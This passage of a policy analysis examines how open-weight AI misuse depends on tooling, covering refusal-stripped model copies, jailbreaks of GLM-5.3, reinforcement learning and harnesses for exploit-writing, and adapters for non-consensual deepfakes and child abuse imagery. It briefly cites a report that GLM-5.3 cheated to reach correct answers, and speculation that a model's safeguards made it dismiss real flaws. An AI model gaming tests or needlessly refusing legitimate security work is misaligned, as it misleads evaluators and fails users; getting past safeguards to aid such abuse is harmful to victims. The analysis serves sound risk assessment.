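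Abliteration offers its version as a hosted service, so customers don't have to download anything. That matters because GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, according to Cornelißen, far more than an ordinary gaming card has. Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the company added a cheaper version in October. A hosted service can still impose limits, and Abliteration says its model won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm.

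People with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can download a modified copy. Stokel-Walker found several on Hugging Face in November, even though the site had removed one in early October. The creator of one copy claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

For GLM-5.3, a modified copy may save effort more than it enables new misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

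### Does mass distribution add risk?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks offering modified models to everyone creates a further risk. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, replies that removal "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else.

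Weidmann is right that the process adds no knowledge, and people have good reasons to want a model that answers. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help, so the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

Download figures partly test both arguments. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study belonged to 1,303 accounts and had at least 43.1 million downloads. According to the study's abstract, the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, but according to the main text, the top five accounts had 60.6%. The main text is probably right, because it also reports that the top 20 accounts, less than 2% of the total, had 85.8%.

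This supports Woodward's premise. The average account supplied about 33,000 downloads, and the top five together supplied about 26 million. Most people who use modified models evidently get them from a few suppliers rather than making their own. It seems very unlikely that most of them could have made one, though some could have and preferred the convenience.

The download figures don't measure how many people downloaded these models or their reasons for doing so. Hugging Face counts repeat downloads, including when a server fetches the same model each time it starts up. One unmodified Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, so modified models are a small part of the total.

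Suppose a million people made those 43 million downloads and one in a thousand intended a crime. Weidmann's description would be fair for everyone but those 1,000. If 100 of them could have removed the safeguards themselves and another 600 could have managed with a jailbreak or an official model without safeguards, the ready-made copies would have made a difference for the remaining 300. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real ones. But Weidmann's argument doesn't rule out a result like this, because it is about what a modified model does and doesn't address Woodward's point about how many people get one.

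Supply is also concentrated, which might mean that a few accounts control it. Three accounts made 52% of the quantized copies in 10a Labs' data, and one account that mainly repackages other people's models had 21.5% of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data. The 21.5% figure is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's estimate that quantized models made up only 10.1% of downloads. The study inferred quantization from labels and treated models without a label as full precision, so 10.1% is probably too low.

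Those accounts are popular, but others could probably replace them. Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on at least one of five other hosting sites, and new quantized copies of small models are quick to make. One of the three largest redistributors, which had 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. If downloads of the same models from other accounts rose soon after it disappeared, that would suggest that redistributors can be replaced quickly, at least for small models.

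## Software that adds capability: reinforcement learning code and harnesses

Removing a model's refusals gives people access to abilities it already has, while reinforcement learning code and harnesses can make a model succeed at tasks it used to fail. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by training the model on its attempts at tasks. A harness changes what information the model gets, what actions it can take and what it can retry while it works, without changing the weights.

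A model's test score depends on how many tasks it refuses as well as on its ability. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and succeeds at half of the other 40, for a score of 20%. Without refusals, it might attempt all 100 and still succeed at half, which would raise its score to 50% with no gain in ability. To find out whether software added ability, researchers have to look at tasks the original model already attempted.

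### Practice instead of examples

In the cheap fine-tuning runs that remove refusals, the model learns by copying example answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. It needs tasks and some way to score attempts at them. In one common version, the model makes n attempts at the same task, and the training code compares each attempt's score r with the average:

advantage of attempt i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

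Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, and an attempt scores 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. If two of eight attempts work, the average is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The code then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It repeats this over many tasks, and the model gradually gets better at them.

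If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Someone therefore has to find tasks that the model can do only some of the time, and write a grader that the model can't exploit. Both take expertise in the subject, which training code doesn't supply.

Reinforcement learning also takes more computing, because the model has to write all its own attempts. With 264 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the tasks produces about 211 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a good speed for a small model on a gaming card, that would take 24 days. Reinforcement learning code therefore includes a fast inference engine. Z.ai's open-source framework, slime, combines the Megatron training library with the SGLang inference engine, according to SemiAnalysis.

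Z.ai's own models suggest how much capability practice can add. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the two differ only in their later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of how well it writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2.

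Z.ai probably changed other parts of the training as well, so the cyber practice may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a doubling without a new base model is a much larger effect than removing refusals had on knowledge tests. Other people can download slime, but to repeat the training they would also need suitable tasks and a lot of computing power. They don't have to repeat it, though, because the weights Z.ai published already include the improvement.

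### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has machine learning skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers further trained the larger version of gpt-oss with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

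They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering questions from public and private collections. It then tested skills such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, mostly with harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. It compared the trained model with a version of o3, one of its best closed models at the time, that had its refusals removed. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, gpt-oss was about as good as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

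The trained model generally scored slightly higher than the other open-weight models. In SecureBio's tests, it scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. On one test the released model scored zero only because it refused to answer, which made the gain from training look enormous. An attacker could get much of the same benefit from cheap fine-tuning and a harness with web access, without OpenAI's reinforcement learning software.

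The cybersecurity results are a better test of added ability because the original model never refused those tasks. The researchers trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They also gave the model a terminal, security software and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints.

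Browsing hardly helped, as the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a further round of reinforcement learning on security puzzles added so little, because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of general reinforcement learning.

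A better harness might prevent some of those failures, but the study used a basic one. The researchers did try letting the model compare several possible next steps and choose the best, which raised scores by no more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching for flaws in code on their own computer might accept that, but an intruder making hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

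The study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, because the researchers didn't give the rival models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. It is weaker evidence about the worst anyone could do with the model, because the training set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues point to other research in which more elaborate harnesses improved results. The study also provides little evidence about how much the same software would add to a stronger model, such as those of late 2026.

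### Inkling without its refusals

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a narrower test that Thinking Machines ran before releasing Inkling. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. These versions provided no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and FAR.AI looked specifically for these capabilities.

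Thinking Machines gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparison was. The company also trained the models to comply rather than to get better at dangerous tasks. The result therefore supports the claim that removing refusals revealed no substantially greater ability, but it doesn't show what an attacker could add with good data and reinforcement learning code.

Both companies measured marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that several releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

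The simulated attackers also had very different resources. Anyone with public fine-tuning code and a small budget can do roughly what Thinking Machines did. OpenAI's attacker had the company's own training software, data that required experts to prepare, and a budget that few criminals have. A million dollars would rent the $22-an-hour Inkling-Small set-up for about five years of continuous use.

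Public frameworks such as slime now cover part of the software gap. Hosted fine-tuning covers more of it, because Tinker's customers can supply their own data and training loops while Thinking Machines runs the hardware. The company acknowledges that this permits more misuse than only letting customers send prompts. Neither comes with a supply of well-graded tasks in a dangerous subject. Reinforcement learning code therefore most helps professional teams that have the data and money but would rather not write the code. Beginners gain very little until one of those teams shares its model.

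### How a harness changes the odds

A harness runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it, saves notes when the conversation gets too long, and can split a job among several copies of the model. It can also check the work and prompt the model to try again.

Checking for mistakes helps a lot on long tasks. In the earlier example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing 50 steps. If a harness catches half of the model's mistakes and lets it retry each of those steps once, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to about 1%, and the chance of finishing rises to 60%. Raising the model's own success rate to 99% would have nearly the same effect.

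A harness can't make up for a step that the model gets wrong on every attempt, or correct mistakes that the harness's checks don't detect. Harnesses should therefore help most when a model can already do each part of a job but can't reliably complete the whole job, which is how Wallace and colleagues described gpt-oss.

### Iozzo's comparison

The nearest thing to a direct test of software against weights comes from Vincenzo Iozzo, a security researcher. In 2026 Iozzo asked six models to find a bug in two compiled programs, which are in the form a computer runs instead of the source code people write. Each model had ten runs. Iozzo then improved the harness and tried again. Four of the models did as follows:

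| Model | Programs solved before | Programs solved with the improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GLM-5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Together, these models went from two successes out of eight to seven out of eight. Their weights stayed the same, so the change comes from the harness or from luck.

The two largest improvements are unlikely to be luck. Suppose the harness makes no difference and the results are independent, and let q be a model's chance of solving a program in a set of runs. The chance that a model fails on both programs and then solves both is (1 − q)² × q², which is at most one in 16. The chance that this happens to both Kimi and Qwen is at most one in 256. GLM-5's single extra success could easily be luck.

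GLM-5.1 succeeded without the improved harness. It has the same architecture as GLM-5, but Z.ai trained it differently after the initial stage. Better training seems to have been enough for GLM-5.1, as a better harness was for GLM-5, so weights and tooling were closer to substitutes than to complements here. If that pattern holds, a particular harness will give less of an advantage as new models become able to succeed without it.

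The comparison is seriously limited because it covers only one bug and the harness contained hints. Models that find one bug may miss the next. If the hints applied only to this bug, the improvement mainly shows that a person who knows what to look for can help a model find it. If the hints also work on other bugs, the harness passes an expert's skill to people who lack it, which would be a substantial tooling effect. Running the unchanged harness on bugs its author had never seen would show which is true.

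Niels Provos, who wrote the harness Iozzo used, makes a broader claim in a post published by APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Provos argues that the ability to find serious flaws lies partly in the harness and isn't limited to the most advanced closed models. With a specialised version of the harness, Provos reproduced some well-known findings and discovered new flaws in widely used software. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as the open-weight GLM-5.1. Because the new flaws weren't known beforehand, the test couldn't have been built around them. But the results don't show how many of the flaws the same models would have found in a simpler harness.

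Security companies have run smaller comparisons, mostly to find out whether open models are good enough for their own work. SRLabs ran a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on a Mac laptop. On two applications, it produced about as many findings as leading cloud models, "but only with the right scaffolding", meaning the harness. The number of findings can overstate a model's ability, since many of them may be doubtful.

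Hacktron kept the harness fixed and changed the model, the reverse of what Iozzo did. On one codebase with 15 scored flaws, DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM-5.2 found seven and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found six. Hacktron suspected that Opus's safeguards had interfered or that it had dismissed real flaws it had found. The models' totals differed by only one or two flaws, so the ranking could change on another codebase.

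In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home*, GLM-5.2 beat Claude at finding a common kind of access-control flaw. Semgrep ran GLM-5.2 in a very simple harness and Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The result shows that an open model can do well with little software around it. But both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Measuring GLM-5.3

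GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks because of its hacking ability, is the strongest case for attributing the risk to the weights. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found in September 2026 that it could build complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic had first seen five months earlier in its own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it isn't a neutral judge of open ones. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute, reached a similar judgement on September 17. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

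GLM-5.3 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In Z.ai's figures, reported for Reuters by Baptista and Chen, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried about Mythos Preview combining flaws into complete attacks.

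Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on the ExploitBench test in Claude Code, a competitor's harness, and allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction. The harness helped GLM-5.3 get its score. Z.ai made the weights but didn't need to supply its own harness, because Claude Code was already available to anyone with a compatible model.

The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required many dependent steps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec doesn't name the harness. The model moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed, so it needs less from a harness than gpt-oss did a year earlier.

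In separate tests, GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that Irregular had added to open-source code. Code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, though in some of these it had already found the flaw by other means. Even so, tests on familiar code probably overstate how well the model would find flaws in a company's private software, and disconnecting it from the internet doesn't solve this problem.

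The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its measurements predate GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

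The seven-month figure comes from a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. A better harness would be much more likely to help with the second problem.

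AISI doesn't name its harness either. It says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. The test networks had no active defenders, which makes every model look better than it would in a real attack.

The lag in months between open and closed models therefore partly reflects differences in tooling. If a good harness gives the best closed models the equivalent of three months of progress and the open models have a poor one, people who download the weights could make up those three months by writing software, without a new model. Tests could also overstate what criminals can do with an open model, since a tester's harness may be better than anything a criminal has.

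### Two views of the friction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks that weights without computing power and tooling are less effective than a complete system, and that people therefore overestimate what an attacker gains by downloading them. Lambert noted that investigators had attributed few serious attacks to GLM-5.3 by October 2026.

The second point, the absence of attributed attacks, is weaker than the first because private use leaves no record with a provider and a victim can rarely tell which model wrote an exploit. GLM-5.3 had also been available for only about two months. The NCSC reported a rise in attacks that began in September, soon after the weights came out. It didn't say which models the attackers used, but the timing makes the lack of attributed attacks less reassuring.

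Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, expects the friction to disappear because attackers will be able to get harnesses and computing from a market instead of building their own. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals already have specialised markets for attack software, payment services and access to hacked networks. No single task holds most of these groups back, so a private model that helps a little with many tasks could change their work considerably. Saxe imagines attackers supervising teams of hacking agents, much as programmers use Claude Code.

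Lambert and Saxe agree that tooling has a large effect. If the weights alone were enough, Lambert would have no grounds for reassurance and sellers in Saxe's market would have little to sell. They disagree about how long attackers will have to wait before someone offers them the rest of the system.

The evidence from autumn 2026 supports Saxe's view of harnesses. Attackers were already using the public frameworks that the NCSC described, and Z.ai could use GLM-5.3 directly in Claude Code. Models that need less help from a harness would shorten the wait further.

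Computing is also cheap for someone who rents it. AISI estimated that one attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same number of tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But developers can monitor attackers who pay them for access, and these prices are a poor guide to the cost of running a model privately. Running GLM-5.3 privately takes expensive hardware. Lambert's point about computing probably applies more to an individual at home than to a gang that can share a server.

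Neither argument is very informative about skill at choosing targets, staying hidden or turning stolen data into money. A harness may help with some of these tasks, but AISI's networks and Irregular's scenarios don't measure how well attackers do against organisations that are watching for them.

### Defenders use it too

Defenders can use the same software to find and fix flaws, or to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. Cloudflare built a harness for auditing code in which some agents search for flaws and others try to disprove their findings. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code, according to traeai. SRLabs' laptop set-up is useful to companies that don't want to send their source code outside the company.

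Training code also has defensive uses. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into models that check text against a safety policy.

Defenders have some advantages with these tools. They can give the harness their source code and let it run for as long as they like. The 367 tries that might expose an intruder would only cost a defender money. But after finding a flaw, a defender has to fix it and install the fix on every affected machine, while an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

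The timing of access can matter more than the tool itself. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept the model from the public. An open release gives attackers and defenders the weights at the same time. Withholding a harness from the public would give defenders a similar head start only if the developer shared it with them privately, and the head start would last only until someone else published a comparable harness.

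## Image and voice generators: adapters aimed at particular people

An adapter that removes a text model's refusals gives people access to knowledge already in the weights, but an adapter for an image generator can add a particular person's face that the weights lack. A general image model may be able to depict a famous actor because its training data contained many labelled pictures of that actor. The data probably contained no labelled pictures of a particular teacher or teenager, so no text prompt will produce a likeness until the model is trained further on a few photographs of that person.

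Neither the base weights nor the fine-tuning code can reproduce a private person's likeness alone. With both, a user can make as many images of that person as they want, including sexual images made without consent.

One modified text model can serve everyone who wants it, and an adapter that imitates a famous singer can spread in the same way. But hardly anyone outside a school would want an adapter that imitates one of its pupils. Someone who wants that pupil's likeness has to train a new adapter, so fine-tuning code matters more when the victim is not well known.

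### Deepfake models on Civitai

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted downloadable models made to imitate real people. They started with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. That is about ten times the number of original modified text models that 10a Labs later found on Hugging Face. Users had downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times, and 80% of the models were LoRA adapters.

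The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped those that few people used and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. They judged that 2,081 were meant to imitate identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women. All but 197 were on Civitai.

Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 musicians and 13 internet personalities. But some of the people further down the list were barely public figures. Uploaders had tagged more than 1,000 models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

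Demand for models aimed at particular people is spread over thousands of targets, whereas downloads of modified text models are concentrated in a few accounts. The top 100 models aimed at particular people had only about 10% of the downloads, and the average model had about 430. Supply was fairly broad too. One account had uploaded 975 models, but 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one, and half of those had uploaded only one. Fine-tuning had evidently become easy enough for many people to try.

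Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter can take as few as 20 images, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They took these figures from model descriptions, a guide and an online video, rather than from training an adapter themselves. They also say that a consumer laptop is enough, which seems optimistic, since 24 gigabytes is the memory of an expensive desktop gaming card. Still, the requirements are clearly small, and people can rent such a card.

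The study doesn't show how many abusive images people made. The researchers generated none, for ethical reasons, and someone who downloads a model may make thousands of images with it or none. Uploaders' intent is also hard to judge from their tags. They tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so they had good reason to avoid the more explicit tag. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

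The number of new "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters in the study imitated real people. LoRA already worked with Stable Diffusion, so better base weights seem to have made the same technique more attractive, as expected if weights and adapter software are complements. But Flux was also easier to customise, and it is unclear from the jump how much of the increase came from that and how much from better pictures.

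Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai later banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July 2025. Adapters are small files, so storage requirements don't slow their spread as they do for the largest text models.

### Political figures on Hugging Face

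A year later, in June 2026, the news site Transformer published *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The article describes one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress, a senior American judge and well-known commentators. The file names showed that the user had made the adapters for a base model used mostly for pornography, so their purpose is much clearer than that of most models in the Civitai count.

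The adapters broke Hugging Face's content policy, although neither US nor British law in force at the time explicitly banned distributing such tools. Hugging Face had not replied to Transformer before the article appeared. After an earlier Transformer investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company had removed some of the models reporters sent it and left others up. In July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking the company what it would do about the problem.

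Transformer's evidence shows that the adapters existed and what they were for, but not how many people used them. Like the Civitai count, it over-represents famous victims, because a journalist can recognise a senator's name in a list of files but not a stranger's.

### Abuse imagery of children

On the two public sites, Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making photorealistic images of children, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse imagery. Offenders share such models elsewhere. The main evidence of this comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts have legal permission to search for child sexual abuse imagery and get it removed.

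The IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is about 2.8 times the monthly average for 2025. The IWF's annual review, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives a slightly higher 2025 figure of 4,586, about 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded that year. The IWF also recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

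The long-term trend in still images is less clear than these comparisons suggest. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports a combined 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024. The 2024 total must therefore have been about 7,000, nearly all still images, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The counts depend on where analysts look and what they can recognise, as well as on how much offenders make. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably miss more as images become more realistic.

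IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that LoRA, a fine-tuning method, "is driving the rapid proliferation" of AI-generated child sexual abuse material because it reduces the skill, time and money needed. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 separate models, some of which imitated identified victims of past abuse, child actors and young influencers. Strangers can use a model of a survivor to keep producing new images years after the abuse ended.

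The IWF also says that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders, and that some forums ban members who use cloud services because a provider could trace them. Downloadable weights and local inference engines therefore matter a great deal to these offenders.

But the claim that LoRA is driving the growth rests on the judgement of analysts who read these forums every day, and the IWF gives no figure for the share of images that involved an adapter. Its report also contains evidence that adapters are becoming less important. Some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from one reference image without further training. If offenders move to those models, withholding fine-tuning code would affect them less each year.

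### Face-swapping before open image models

People made sexual deepfakes for years before anyone released a general image model. In December 2017, Reddit users were already putting the faces of famous women into pornography. DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program that later became popular, learned two faces from pictures of each and redrew one in place of the other. Users supplied the pictures and did the training, so the developers published mainly code.

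This is the closest real case to misuse caused by tooling without an open general model. In the earlier notation, M(0,1) was above zero. The case doesn't fully isolate the effect of tooling, because users also shared partly trained face models to save time, but those models worked only on faces.

Most people needed more than the code, however. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that the early programs required a lot of technical skill and gave uneven results. DeepFaceLab's GitHub page sent users who needed help to MrDeepFakes, a site that hosted sexual deepfakes and ran a forum for the people who made them. The first large community, on Reddit, had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in 2018, and many of them moved to MrDeepFakes. Instruction from other users therefore helped make the code usable, and it continued after the Reddit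 ban.

People who couldn't or wouldn't learn to make deepfakes paid someone else. Researchers studied 20 "nudification" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and published their findings in an article for USENIX, a computing association. They report that people who took commissions on MrDeepFakes charged an average of $87.50 for a video, while the websites charged an average of $0.64, presumably for a still picture. The price of the same thing therefore fell by less than these figures imply, but the fall was certainly large.

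Published code alone had already harmed women, even when the pictures were of lower quality, but the harm grew greatly once general weights and easier software were available together. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that allowed misuse by people without technical expertise.

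### Voices

Voice cloning has gone through a similar change. Some systems need training for each speaker. The user fine-tunes a general speech model on recordings of one person, usually several minutes or more, to produce a file that can be used to generate speech or singing in that voice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes models on Hugging Face that each imitated one politician, which fits this pattern. Fine-tuning code is essential here, at least for whoever makes the file.

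The other kind copies a voice from a short sample. During its original training on recordings of thousands of speakers, the model learns to continue a speech sample in the same voice. The user then gives it a recording and a text, and the weights don't change. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers described in January 2023, needed three seconds of speech. Microsoft didn't release that model, but later open models work in much the same way. One of them is Microsoft's own VibeVoice, which the company partly withdrew soon after release.

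The weights and inference code of a short-sample model are enough to clone a voice. Withholding the fine-tuning code would protect nobody from cloning, and a developer who wanted to prevent it would have to withhold the weights or the part of the model that processes the sample.

Image models are moving the same way. For *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the research group AI Forensics tested nine of the most prominent image-editing models on Hugging Face. Given one AI-generated picture of a clothed person, seven of the nine produced an undressed version without anyone having to train an adapter.

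The table shows what the person making the imitation needs in each case.

| System | Open general weights | Separate training for each victim |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping program | No | Yes |
| Image model with an adapter | Yes | Yes, unless someone has shared an adapter |
| Recent image-editing model | Yes | No |
| Voice model trained on one speaker | Usually | Yes, unless someone has shared the result |
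| Short-sample voice model | Yes | No |
| Hosted app | No | No |

Fine-tuning code therefore had its largest effect on images between 2022 and about 2025, when open models were good enough to be worth adapting but couldn't yet copy a face from one photograph.

### Hosted apps and ordinary victims

The last row of the table gives the main rival explanation. If most victims are people whose photo someone uploaded to a website or chatbot, downloadable adapters may account for only a small part of the harm.

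The largest known episode supports this. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok, the closed chatbot built into the social network X, made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. X had just introduced one-click image editing, so users didn't need weights, a graphics card or code. "Sexualised" covers much more than nudity, but even a small fraction of the estimate would exceed the number of images the IWF has found in any year.

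School cases also support this. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped to make or circulate the pictures. It seems unlikely that all 11 had trained adapters.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also have evidence about who the victims are. They put their own image-editing pages on Hugging Face, where such pages let visitors run a model in the browser for free. They recorded what visitors asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. After a week they had 1,081 different requests, and an AI model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person.

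That last figure is very different from the list of actors and musicians on Civitai. The contrast suggests that people use adapters for celebrities and hosted tools for everyone else, although the researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The 73% may be too high, because visitors who got an error could reword the request, and each new wording counted separately.

The hosted pages also show why the two explanations overlap, since a visitor needs no software but whoever sets up the page uses open weights and an inference engine. Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed the code of popular pages and found that only 3% checked the output, usually with the removable filter that came with Stable Diffusion. Commercial nudification sites may work similarly, with an operator who fine-tunes an open model once and sells access to thousands of customers. The harm to a victim of such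 a site comes from the hosted app, the open weights and the fine-tuning code together, so it can't be divided among them.

Hosted tools probably account for most victims who aren't famous, but for much less of what the IWF sees on forums whose members refuse to use cloud services, or of the trade in adapters that imitate known victims. An app's operator is a small professional team with money at stake, so losing access to public fine-tuning code would slow it down but probably wouldn't stop it.

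Statistics about victims can't establish the proportions, because they rarely record which software was used. The IWF cites a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. A child can't know whether the person used an adapter or a website. In Britain, children filed 420 reports of suspected fake images of themselves in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Those figures don't separate images made with AI from images made with ordinary photo editing.

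The IWF says that an image's metadata can show which model, software and adapters were used to make it, unless someone has stripped the metadata out. Counting how often adapters appear in the surviving metadata would give the first direct estimate of their role. The estimate would be biased towards careless offenders, but it would still be better than guessing from download figures.

### Why hacking and biology may be different

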